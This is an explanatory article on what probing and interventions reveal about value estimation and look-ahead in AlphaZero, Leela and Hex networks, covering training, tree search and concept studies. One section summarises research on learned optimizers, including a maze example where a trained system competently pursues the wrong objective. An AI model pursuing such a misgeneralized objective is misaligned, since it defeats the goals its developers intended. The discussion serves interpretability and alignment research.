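# What probing reveals about value and look-ahead inside chess and Go networks

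## How AlphaZero-style networks are trained, and what is being asked of them

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules of each game and let it improve by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For chess, this took nine hours and 44 million games. After training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, and lost none. Open projects later used the same method, including Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), which plays chess, and Leela Zero and KataGo, which play Go. Leela Zero and Leela are separate programs.

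Every program in this family has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a board position and, in one pass, ranks the moves and estimates who will win. The search is hand-written code that plays out possible continuations and runs the network on each new position. When the search is running, it is fairly clear why the program prefers a move, because the search has compared how the alternatives turn out.

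The network plays well even without search, but how it does so is harder to describe. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, measured Leela's network at over 2600 on the rating scale of Lichess, a chess website, with a single pass per move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, got between 2099 and 2306 for the same network, depending on the length of the games. They randomised the opening moves, which may explain some of the gap. Both results are far above the site's average rating. The network may pick a move because something inside it amounts to an estimate that the move wins, or it may apply many learned patterns that usually coincide with winning. Both would produce good moves, so the moves alone can't show which explanation is right.

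### One trunk, two heads

A network of this kind is a stack of layers. In Leela, each of the 64 squares has its own list of 768 numbers, which 15 layers rewrite in turn. The numbers at any stage are called the network's activations. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which compute, for every pair of squares, how much one should draw on the information at the other. The shared layers are called the trunk.

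Two output modules, called heads (unrelated to attention heads), take the trunk's final output as input. The policy head gives a probability for every legal move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, Leela's version has 1,862 entries, one for each move that could ever be legal, and the program masks out those that are illegal in the current position. The value head estimates the result of the game. In AlphaZero it outputs a single number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). Leela's value head gives probabilities for win, draw and loss, which the search reduces to one number, in the simplest version by subtracting the probability of a loss from that of a win.

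The value head rates positions, not individual moves. Rating a move requires playing it and running the network again on the resulting position. Doing this for every legal move and choosing the best is a one-move value comparison. It is a useful baseline for the policy head, which ranks moves without running the network on each resulting position.

"Move" here means one turn by one player, which chess players call a ply, so the third move of a line is the first player's second turn.

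### The search and its selection rule

The search is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. It builds a tree of positions from the current one, the root, and adds one position in each simulation. A simulation starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network then runs once on that position. The policy head's probabilities become the "priors" of the moves available there. The search averages the value head's estimate into the running value of every move on the path back to the root, flipping the estimate's sign at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

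On the way down, at each position, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest score under this rule:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average of the value estimates that earlier simulations found below the move, on the scale from −1 to +1. $P(a)$ is the prior. $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has taken this move from the position, and $N$ is the total number of visits to all the moves there. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second part relative to the first. The second part is a bonus for moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely taken. It shrinks each time the search takes the move and grows slowly when the search takes other moves. A move with poor results therefore gets a few visits while its bonus is large and hardly any afterwards.

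AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games. To vary the games, it added some noise to the priors at the root and chose each move at random, with probability proportional to its visits there. In matches it played the move with the most visits.

### The loss

The training games supply, for each position, the share of visits that each move received, which is a list of fractions $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the final result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ in small steps so as to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

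$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value head's estimate $v$. Similar positions lead to wins in some games and losses in others, so the estimate that minimizes this error over many games is the average result. This makes $v$ a forecast of the result when both sides play as the program does in training, which can differ from the result under perfect play.

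The second term compares the policy head's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with the visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It is smallest when the two are identical, so training pushes the policy head to match the visit shares. The last term penalises large weights, with a constant $k$ setting the strength of the penalty, and matters little here.

Developers have tried other targets for the value head. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018), a post by a member of Leela's development team, discusses training it towards the average value that the search found for a position, instead of the game outcome described above. The value head then learns to reproduce the search's evaluation of the position.

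The search and the network improve each other. The search usually finds better moves than the policy head proposed. Training shifts the policy head towards those moves, so the next search starts from better priors.

### What the visit counts keep and what they lose

Take a position with three legal moves. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Move | Winning chance | Visits out of 800 | Policy target |
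|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 700 | 0.875 |
| B | 58% | 80 | 0.10 |
| C | 35% | 20 | 0.025 |

The policy target is each move's visits divided by 800. It preserves the order of the moves but not the distances between them. A's winning chance is only four points higher than B's, yet A gets almost nine times the weight, while B's is 23 points higher than C's and B gets four times the weight. A network that assigned probabilities in proportion to the winning chances (0.40, 0.37 and 0.23) would have a policy loss of about 0.94 on this position, against 0.44 for a network that matched the target.

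The size of a margin affects the visits, but so do the priors, and the two effects can't be separated using the policy target alone. As a search goes on, the selection scores of the moves move closer together, as *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) illustrates, so we can work out which priors would bring a search to rest at a given set of visits. With $c$ set to 3, priors of 0.690, 0.156 and 0.154 do this for the position above, where all three moves then score about 0.32. If B's winning chance were 50% instead of 58%, and the priors were 0.556, 0.294 and 0.150, all three moves would score about 0.31 at the same 700, 80 and 20 visits. A's lead over B would be twelve points instead of four, but the policy target would be the same.

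Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved a general version of this. They showed that the visit shares approximate the list of probabilities $\mathbf{y}$ that maximises

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}[\mathbf{P},\mathbf{y}]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\mathbf{y}$ has moved from the priors $\mathbf{P}$. So the target is a compromise between the values that the search found and the opinion the policy head already had. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of simulations. A short search leaves the target close to the priors, and a very long one pushes nearly everything onto the best move, however slim its lead. Grill and colleagues also point out a blind spot. The search improves the target only for moves that it tries at least once, and a good move with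 a tiny prior may need a large number of simulations before that happens.

The value head loses detail in a different way. If the invented chances were real frequencies, and the program drew its moves in proportion to the visits, games from this position would end in a win about 61% of the time, and the value head would learn that one figure. Neither target includes the separate values of 62% for A and 58% for B. The network can get these values only indirectly, through what it learns about the positions that A and B lead to.

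The policy head is trained to match the visit counts from a search, and winning affects its part of the loss only through that search. Because the search compares values, a network that compared values internally would be well suited to matching its output, but other networks could match it too.

### Three ways to arrive at a good move

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as an illustration, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a pawn can take it. That capture is Black's only reply, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If a network without search puts most of its probability on the knight move, it could have arrived at that choice in at least three ways.

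The network may have estimated each move's chance of winning and used those estimates to choose. If so, the trunk would contain, somewhere, a quantity for each move, including the knight move, that tracks its chance of winning, and a step that favours the move with the largest. If the estimate for the knight move fell far enough and everything else stayed the same, the network should play a different move.

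The network may instead have looked ahead along a line of play without comparing estimates of each candidate move's chance of winning, which it need not compute. Its activations would then contain information about the pawn's capture and the rook's arrival on h4, and the fact that the rook gives mate there would influence the network's preference for the knight move. Look-ahead here means using information about later moves within one pass through the network.

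The network may instead have responded to patterns in the current position. In millions of training games, the search may often have given a knight move many visits when the enemy king was hemmed in, the knight could reach a square next to it and a rook had access to the right file. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once), which a network could recognise from its geometry alone. A large collection of rules based on such patterns, each adding a little to the probability of some move, might play strong chess without representing any future moves.

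These three accounts can all be true. A network might look ahead in sharp tactical positions and rely on patterns in quiet ones, as human players do, and Jenner and colleagues explicitly limit their claim of look-ahead in Leela to certain positions. Within one position, a network could also use patterns to find a candidate move and then look ahead to favor or reject it. So anyone presenting evidence for one account has to state the range of positions it applies to.

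### Whether the network has an objective of its own

The distinction also matters for trained systems outside games. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. Good results don't make a system an optimizer by this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the search for a good design. Training is always an optimizer in this sense, because it searches for weights that lower the loss, but the network it produces may or may not be one.

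The definition rightly depends on what happens inside the network. A network that estimated the winning chance of each move and chose the highest would fit it well, with winning chance as the objective. A network made of patterns would be closer to the bottle cap. A network that looked ahead without comparing lines would be harder to classify. It would handle candidate lines, which resembles search, but whether "this line ends in mate" counts as an explicitly represented objective depends partly on how strictly one reads the definition.

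The difference between the two networks matters even if both play good chess, because they may fail differently in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to walk through mazes to a door, where every door in training happens to be red. Reaching the door and reaching something red earn the same reward until the program meets a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. In such a situation, a system with an objective may competently pursue the wrong one, while a system of patterns is more likely to fail piecemeal, wherever a pattern no longer coincides with success.

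Hubinger and colleagues offer reasons to expect either outcome. Developers spend far more computation on training a network than on running it once, which favours doing the work in training and ending up with finely tuned rules of thumb. Against that stands the variety of situations. In their simplified model, training has a total budget $P$ of optimising effort. It spends $f(x)$ of this on building a network that can do an amount $x$ of optimising for itself, and spreads the rest over $N$ different situations. Each situation then benefits from

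$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

and as $N$ grows the second part dominates. They name chess and Go as games where tuning alone does not scale, and guess that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

The model assumes that each situation needs an entirely separate solution, but chess positions share a lot of structure, so the pull towards internal search is probably weaker than the formula suggests. The networks considered here also differ from the case Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because their policy target comes from a real search whose results they learn to imitate. This makes it easier to play well from patterns, but it also rewards any internal process that resembles the search. Theory doesn't settle whether these networks learn to search internally, so answering that requires looking inside them.

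### Four tests, and the tools for them

Researchers can test whether the supposed quantity can be read from the network's activations, whether changing it changes the move, whether the finding holds on unusual positions, and whether the value estimate and the chosen move agree. Each test catches something the others miss.

Researchers usually read a quantity out of a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the position from the network's activations. The property might be the material balance or the third move of the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't compute the property, since the activations encode the whole board in some form and the probe may work out the answer itself. The standard control is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the two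 accuracies.

The logit lens passes a middle layer's activations through the policy head to show which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero while keeping the rescaling steps between them. Because the policy head was trained only on the trunk's final output, an odd result from an early layer may reflect a mismatch of format more than a real preference.

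A successful probe for winning chances proves very little, because all three accounts predict it. The value head computes its estimate from the trunk, so the trunk must contain this information in some form, whether or not the policy head uses it. Stronger evidence would be separate estimates for separate candidate moves, present before the network selects one.

Researchers use three tools to answer the second question. In activation patching, they run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one pawn removed. They then repeat the first run with one activation replaced by its value from the second. If the output changes a lot, that activation carried information that the output depends on. The choice of alteration matters. Jenner and colleagues looked for changes to the board that strongly affected Leela's top move but barely affected a weaker network, to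 filter out simple rules the two networks shared.

Ablation means setting a component to zero and measuring what changes. The component can be as large as a layer or as small as one attention entry, the number that sets how much one square draws on another in one attention head. Leela computes about 1.5 million of these entries per pass. The component may never be zero in normal play, so some of the damage can come from the unusual value itself. Ablating other components of similar size helps to judge how much.

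Steering means adding a chosen direction to the network's activations, for example one that corresponds to giving less weight to the opponent's threats, and checking whether its moves shift accordingly. The natural control is a random direction of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction affects the network's output.

Papers usually report effects on a move's probability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because a drop from 50% to 40% and a drop from 2% to 1% are hard to compare as percentages. On this scale the first drop is 0.41 and the second is 0.70. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%.

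These interventions can show that the network uses a piece of information, but they are less good at showing what the information means. Because both heads read the same trunk, shifting its activations along a "winning" direction may also disturb the representation of threats or material. To support the first account, an experiment would have to raise or lower the estimate for one move and find that the move's probability changes in the same direction.

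The third question requires testing networks on positions that are rare or absent in the training games. In ordinary positions, patterns and winning coincide, so testing on them cannot distinguish the accounts. Puzzles are better for this, especially those in which the winning move looks bad, such as giving up a queen. Sandmann and colleagues think the puzzles they use most likely never came up in Leela's training. They are also a biased sample, because someone selected them for having a single surprising solution. A network that fails many puzzles may still play normal games using the process that the puzzles seem to rule out.

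The last question can be tested by playing each legal move, reading the value head on the resulting positions, and checking whether the best-rated move is also the policy head's top choice. Agreement is weak evidence that the network picks moves by winning chances, because both heads learned from the same games and would often agree even if neither influenced the other. Disagreement is stronger evidence against that idea, but the policy head may sometimes be right where the comparison is wrong, because it imitates a search of hundreds of simulations while the value head gives a single estimate without search. The idea is harder to defend when the value head is right and the policy head is wrong. On puzzles where Leela's middle layers find the winning move but its final output picks another, Sandmann and colleagues found that the value head preferred the winning move to the network's choice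 97.0% of the time.

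## Chess concepts read out of AlphaZero's activations

Chess players judge a position by named concepts such as material (who has more, or better, pieces), king safety and how freely the pieces can move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022; first version 2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for these concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. The study covers what a probe can read from the trunk and how well human concepts predict the value head's output, but not whether the policy head uses the concepts to choose a move.

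### The network and the list of concepts

AlphaZero's trunk has 20 layers, each of which adds its output to the activations it receives. The layers use convolutions, which combine information from nearby squares, instead of the attention heads in the Leela network described above. The team trained the network for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, slightly longer than the original AlphaZero, and examined copies saved during training. They ran the network without search, so "the network's move" in their results means the move the policy head prefers.

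"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple example is a function that gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The paper's 116 custom concepts include whether the player to move is in check, whether that player can capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move.

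The other concepts came from Stockfish 8, released in 2016. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Stockfish evaluated positions with a handwritten formula until 2020, when a small neural network became its main evaluation. The formula combines separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features into a total score. Another term, imbalance, adjusts the material count for particular combinations of pieces. The formula rates the position as it stands, and Stockfish's search looks ahead.

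### The probes and their controls

The positions came from 100,000 random games in ChessBase, a database of human games. Each probe for a concept with a range of values used 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for choosing its settings and another 30,000 for testing. Probes for yes-or-no concepts used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left fewer positions for rarer concepts, but always at least 50,000 for training.

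Each probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. If $z_d$ stands for the activations at layer $d$ and $c$ for the true value of the concept, training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\big(w^{\top}z_d + b - c\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

averaged over the positions, where $b$ is a constant. The last term adds up the sizes of the weights and multiplies them by $\lambda$. It pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, an extra function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The team trained a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and saved copy, and left the network itself unchanged.

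For concepts with a range of values, the score is $r^2$, the share of the variation in the concept that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50%, which guessing would achieve, counts as zero.

The probes are deliberately simple, because a more powerful probe could compute the concepts itself. Layers can only make information about the position easier to read, not add to it. A higher score at layer 10 than at layer 1 therefore means that the layers in between have partly computed the concept, or something closely related to it.

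The study has three controls. A probe on the raw input shows how much of a concept a weighted sum can recover without the network. A probe on the untrained network shows what random weights contribute, since mixing the input into many more numbers can make some concepts easier to read by accident. Probes trained to predict random labels scored zero everywhere.

### What the network learns, when and where

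McGrath and colleagues plotted each concept's score against training time and depth. In many of the plots, the score is low at the input and in the untrained network, and it often stays low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rises quickly through the early layers and levels off, typically past layer 10. The team infers that the network has finished computing these concepts about halfway through its layers, and that the later layers select moves or compute features the team did not test for.

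Several concepts depart from this pattern or are hard to read in part of the network:

| Concept | What it measures | How well the probe reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish's overall rating | Best at layer 10, after a million steps |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent threatens mate in one move | Improves all the way through the network |
| Threats | Stockfish's points for threats | Improves during training, then declines as AlphaZero gets stronger |
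| Material | Stockfish's rating of the pieces on the board | After 100,000 steps, less readable from later layers |
| Imbalance | Stockfish's adjustment for combinations of pieces | Readable from early layers, not from the last |

A probe's score can decline even if the network still represents the concept. Stockfish's threats term is a fairly crude formula, and a stronger network may evaluate threats in ways it doesn't capture. The network may also store a concept in a form that no weighted sum can read. These probes are therefore better evidence that information is present than that it is absent.

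AlphaZero's network is not public, so *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) repeated the concept detection on open-source chess models. Pálsson and Björnsson applied the same probing method to the neural network that Stockfish now uses, according to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

### Hints of look-ahead in the probe's mistakes

McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05% of test positions (about 15 of 30,000) where their best probe for the total score made its largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen during an exchange of pieces.

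"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" suggests that Stockfish and AlphaZero need different things from an evaluation. Stockfish's search plays out a sequence of captures before relying on its evaluation formula, so the formula can count a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of the exchange, so its value head has to allow for the coming capture, and the trunk has to contain something that reflects it. The paper calls this a minimal form of look-ahead.

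The explanation is plausible, but a network could make the same errors by recognising patterns. An attacked queen is visible in the current position, so the network could follow a rule that lowers a player's prospects when their queen is under attack, without representing the capture as a future event. The mate-threat concept is also ambiguous. Its definition refers to a move the opponent could make next, but a network may recognise common mating arrangements by their shape.

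### Predicting the value head from human concepts

A successful probe leaves open what the concept has to do with the network's output. To connect the two, the team tried to predict the value head's estimate from human concepts alone:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_Nc_N + b)$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_N$ are the concept values for a position, and the weights $w$ measure how much each one counts. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1, as the value head does. For example, if the weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 0.6 for a knight, and $b$ were zero, a player a pawn up would get an estimate of 0.20 and a player a knight up would get 0.54. A player with both advantages would get 0.66, because an extra pawn adds less to the estimate when the player is already winning. The team fitted the weights for each saved copy of the network on 100,000 positions, minimising the absolute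 difference between this prediction and the value head's estimate.

In one version, the only concepts were the differences in how many pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens each side had. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns. Chess books usually give three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The weights moved close to these values after about 128,000 training steps, although nobody had given AlphaZero any piece values.

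The other version used six of Stockfish's terms, rescaled to make their weights comparable. In the untrained network, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant first, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but didn't grow substantially until 32,000, around the time probes began to read these concepts well. Imbalance got a small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon fell to roughly zero. These step counts are based on confidence intervals across three training runs.

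Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, gave a similar account from AlphaZero's games. Before seeing the other results, he compared versions from four stages of training, using 100 games between each pair of neighbouring stages. The version from 32,000 training steps won every game against the one from 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. The version from 64,000 steps won 79 games against the one from 32,000 and lost one. He thought the main difference was its understanding of king safety when the two sides had different kinds of pieces.

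This is good evidence of how the value head's judgments develop, but weak evidence of how the network produces them. The regression calculates the concepts directly from the board, so it doesn't use the trunk's activations. Any program that forecasts results well will rate positions with extra material more highly, whether or not it counts pieces. The concepts also tend to occur together, since a side with more pieces often controls more space, so the regression has to divide the weight between them.

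How easily probes can read a concept is also separate from how well it predicts the value output. Probes could read imbalance from the early layers, yet it had almost no weight in predicting the value head's output. Material was a strong predictor but became harder to read from the later layers. Those layers may have merged it into a broader judgment of the position, though the study doesn't test this.

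### The policy head's openings

The study examines the policy head mainly through its opening moves. At the start of training, the policy head gave White's 20 possible first moves about the same probability. After a million steps, its preferences were about as concentrated as an even choice among seven moves. Most of the change came quickly. The opening moves 1. d4 and 1. e4, which advance a central pawn two squares, became popular within a short period after about 25,000 steps. By 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four of Black's 20 replies to 1. e4 had risen from 20% to 80%.

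McGrath and colleagues note that this happens around the time the value head comes to depend on material and mobility, and they suggest that the network then "understands" enough to recognise good openings. That may be true, but the timing is weak evidence, since the policy and value heads learn from the same games and would probably improve together anyway.

The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, shows more directly how the policy head chooses. Black's two main replies are a knight move (3...Nf6) and a pawn move (3...a6), and many players now consider them equally good. AlphaZero was trained four times from different random starting weights. The policy head gave the knight move 93% and 89% in two runs, and the pawn move 89% and 86% in the other two. In each run, the other reply got at most 8%.

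If the two replies really are about equally good, a large difference in winning chances can't explain such lopsided preferences, and the training method is a better explanation. Visit counts depend on the priors as well as on the values, so a small early lead for one move can grow during training and survive to the end. The network may still compare values internally, because it could turn a tiny difference in estimated value into a 90% preference. But the policy head's probabilities partly reflect the history of a particular training run, so a strong preference for a move isn't evidence of a large expected advantage.

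### Where the list of concepts runs out

McGrath and colleagues write that approaches like theirs "only represent correlation and not causation". Some methods test for causes, but they require the researcher to assume in advance how the concepts influence one another, and the team did not want to make an assumption that might misrepresent the network.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" acknowledges that its concepts mostly describe the early layers. Their scores level off or fall in the second half of the network, so the network probably computes things there that the concepts don't cover. To look for these, the paper uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the activations down into recurring patterns without using labels. Some of the patterns made sense to a chess player, but most of those in the later layers, which are closest to the move choice, remain unexplained.

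An Alignment Forum linkpost to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* is positive about the study but raises the concern that it relies on concepts someone could write as code, which may be hard in less tidy domains than chess. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* later looked for concepts in AlphaZero without starting from human ones.

### Concepts and behaviour in Hex

A network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does, so Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of play. They studied Hex, which has no captures or draws. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and the first to connect their two opposite edges wins. The team used a publicly available program trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9×9 board. Its network has eight layers of 512 units, and its search looks at 64 positions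 per move. When it moved first, which guarantees a win with perfect play, it beat MoHex, a strong conventional program, in 92% of games.

Hex players learn certain arrangements of pieces called templates. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of the same color with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. The study covers nine concepts. Four are templates in the interior of the board (the bridge and three larger ones), and one covers connections to an edge. Two concern ladders, in which one player keeps pushing along an edge and the other has to block every move. The last two are kinds of cells that aren't worth filling, dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which effectively belong to one player already.

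For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards. They placed the template on an empty board and added enemy pieces at random. Boards without the concept had the same numbers of pieces, but the template's pieces were scattered. Each concept came in two versions. In the short-term version, chains connect the template to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. The long-term version lacks these chains, and the template is useful but doesn't win immediately.

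The Hex researchers used a different control from the one in the chess study. They moved every cell of each board to another place, using the same rearrangement for every board. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The researchers then trained probes on the network's activations for these boards and subtracted their accuracy from that of the ordinary probes. The difference, which they call selectivity, measures how much the network's processing helps with real Hex patterns in particular.

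Selectivity was high for most short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. It was low for the two ladder concepts, mainly because the control probes also did well on them. Ladders occur along the edges, where few arrangements are possible, so a probe can learn to spot them without much help from the network. Dead and captured cells also scored lower than the other concepts.

Probes read short-term concepts best from the final layers and long-term concepts best from the middle layers. This also held in smaller networks with two and four layers. The researchers suggest two possible reasons but test neither. Short-term concepts may need information from across the whole board, which takes more layers to combine, or they may appear late because they feed directly into the policy head's choice of move.

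The tests of play put the program in positions where it had to use a concept to win. For the bridge, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the program has to fill the other or lose. Each concept had 100 such boards. By the end of training, the program could use all seven concepts that help a player connect. It did worse with dead and captured cells, and in about 25% of those tests it played a move that could not affect the result.

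AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one won position, where most moves had estimated values above 0.98, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A program that maximised only its chance of winning would play like this, since a faster win would be worth no more. However, these games used search, which compares values explicitly, so they don't show that the network does the same on its own.

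### Whether the search or the network learns first

The search began to pass the tests of play before the policy head did, about halfway through training. Lovering and colleagues also compared when each measure first rose 5% above its starting level, and found that play improved before the probe results did. They conclude that the search discovers the concepts, and that the network absorbs them as the policy head learns to match the search. The network could instead have learned a concept through the value head first, and the search could then have benefited from it.

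The result fits the training method, but the tests favour the search. In the bridge test, filling the second cell completes the chain and ends the game, so the search only has to try that move once to see the win, however the network evaluates the position. The policy head has to recognise the winning move without trying any moves. The pass rates also don't show some earlier learning, because the program's score for the correct move, relative to the alternatives, started to rise before the program began choosing it. The team checked whether this early learning was about which cells are next to each other, and found that the network learned the layout of the board only later.

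### Reading a concept and using it

The Hex tests show that the policy head can find the right move without search on artificial boards unlike those it meets in self-play. These boards are a harder test than the chess study's positions from human games, though those also differ from the network's training data. The tests can't show that the network finds the move by using the representation that the probe detected. Lovering and colleagues say that they did not test this, or check whether the network fails to recognise a concept on the same boards where it fails to use it. They also acknowledge that a program could pass by following one general rule, to block any chain that is about to win. They argue that the program would still need the concept to apply the rule, and that the results differed slightly between concepts.

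The chess probes don't favour any of the three accounts of how the network picks a move. A network that picks moves by learned patterns could still use concepts such as king safety, for example by favouring checks when the enemy king is exposed. The concepts also describe the position as a whole, so even a perfect probe for the total score at layer 10 would not show that the network has separate estimates for individual moves.

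Neither study tried the more direct test of steering the network along the direction a probe had found for a concept. Sandmann and colleagues later looked more closely at move choice by measuring how the top-ranked moves at each layer of Leela would change Stockfish's concept scores.

It is unclear how well these concepts hold up in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probed a chess network with 270 million weights and 18 layers, and found that human concepts became harder to read in its deeper layers, much as in AlphaZero. The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places, so it may depend more on familiar arrangements than its strength suggests. However, it isn't an AlphaZero-style program, and AlphaZero may generalise better.

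*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes on the chess network Leela could predict the opponent's future moves even when activation patching found no strong direct effect of this information on the network's choice.

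## Concepts extracted from AlphaZero's search trees

McGrath and colleagues could probe only for predefined concepts, and few of those explained AlphaZero's later layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started from AlphaZero's search instead. They collected lines of play that the search preferred, looked for directions in the network's activations that distinguished those lines from worse ones, and tried to teach the resulting concepts to four of the world's best chess players. An earlier version, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), also includes an experiment in which the team altered the activations. The main text of the 2025 article omits this experiment.

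### From a search tree to a direction

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network stores each one as a direction in a layer's activations. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation. The weighted sum of the activations scores how strongly a position shows the concept, as in the probes for human-defined concepts.

A static concept is a property of a single position, such as whether White has a bishop. Finding its direction requires positions that people have labelled as containing it. A dynamic concept is part of a plan and appears over a sequence of positions, such as when one side gradually restricts the opponent's pieces. Nobody has to label these sequences, because the search has already ranked the lines.

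The procedure starts with one position and AlphaZero's search tree for it. The team takes the line that the search prefers and a second line from the same tree with a lower value estimate or fewer visits. If the two lines are about equal on both counts, the team discards the pair, since the preference may be arbitrary. It then runs the network on every position along both lines and records the activations at one layer. If $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ for those after $t$ moves of the worse one, the concept's direction $v$ is the solution to

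$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v^{\top}z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the lines. At every depth, the position on the preferred line must score at least as high as its counterpart on the worse line. Many directions may satisfy this condition, and the procedure picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, so that most of them are zero, as in the earlier probes. To give a useful answer, the scores also have to differ by some margin, because a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy every inequality. The problem is convex, meaning that a solution no small change can improve is also the best one overall, so standard software can solve it reliably.

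Suppose, with invented numbers, that the layer has only three activations and the lines are two moves long.

| Position | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| After move 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |

If the preferred line has to score at least 1 higher each time, the weights (0, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0, 0) would both work. The procedure would choose the second set because its total size is 0.5, compared with 2 for the first, so the concept would depend on the first activation alone.

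Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the team reverses the inequality, so that the preferred line has to score lower than the worse one. When a concept matters only to the player carrying out the plan, the team compares every second position. To reduce noise, it also adds worse lines that branch off from the preferred line later, up to five moves before its end.

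Finding a direction in this way proves little by itself. The layer the team used most, the last one in the trunk, has 16,384 activations for each position, while a tree with lines ten moves long yields only a few dozen inequalities. With so many more weights than inequalities, some direction will almost always separate the two sets of positions, even if the preferred line has no unifying idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates were already familiar concepts or fitted only one position, and they used two filters to remove them.

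### The teachability and novelty filters

To narrow the search before filtering, the team compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart and kept positions where their policy heads preferred different moves. A concept that matters in such positions is more likely to be one the network learned late in training.

The teachability filter checks whether a weaker network can learn the concept from examples. For each direction, the team gathered "prototypes", other positions where the same direction separates the preferred line from a worse one at every depth. The student was the latest of AlphaZero's earlier saved copies whose top move matched the full network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that it understood chess but probably not the concept. The team then trained the student to reproduce the full network's policy probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested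 it on the rest. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, which the article links to the 20% requirement.

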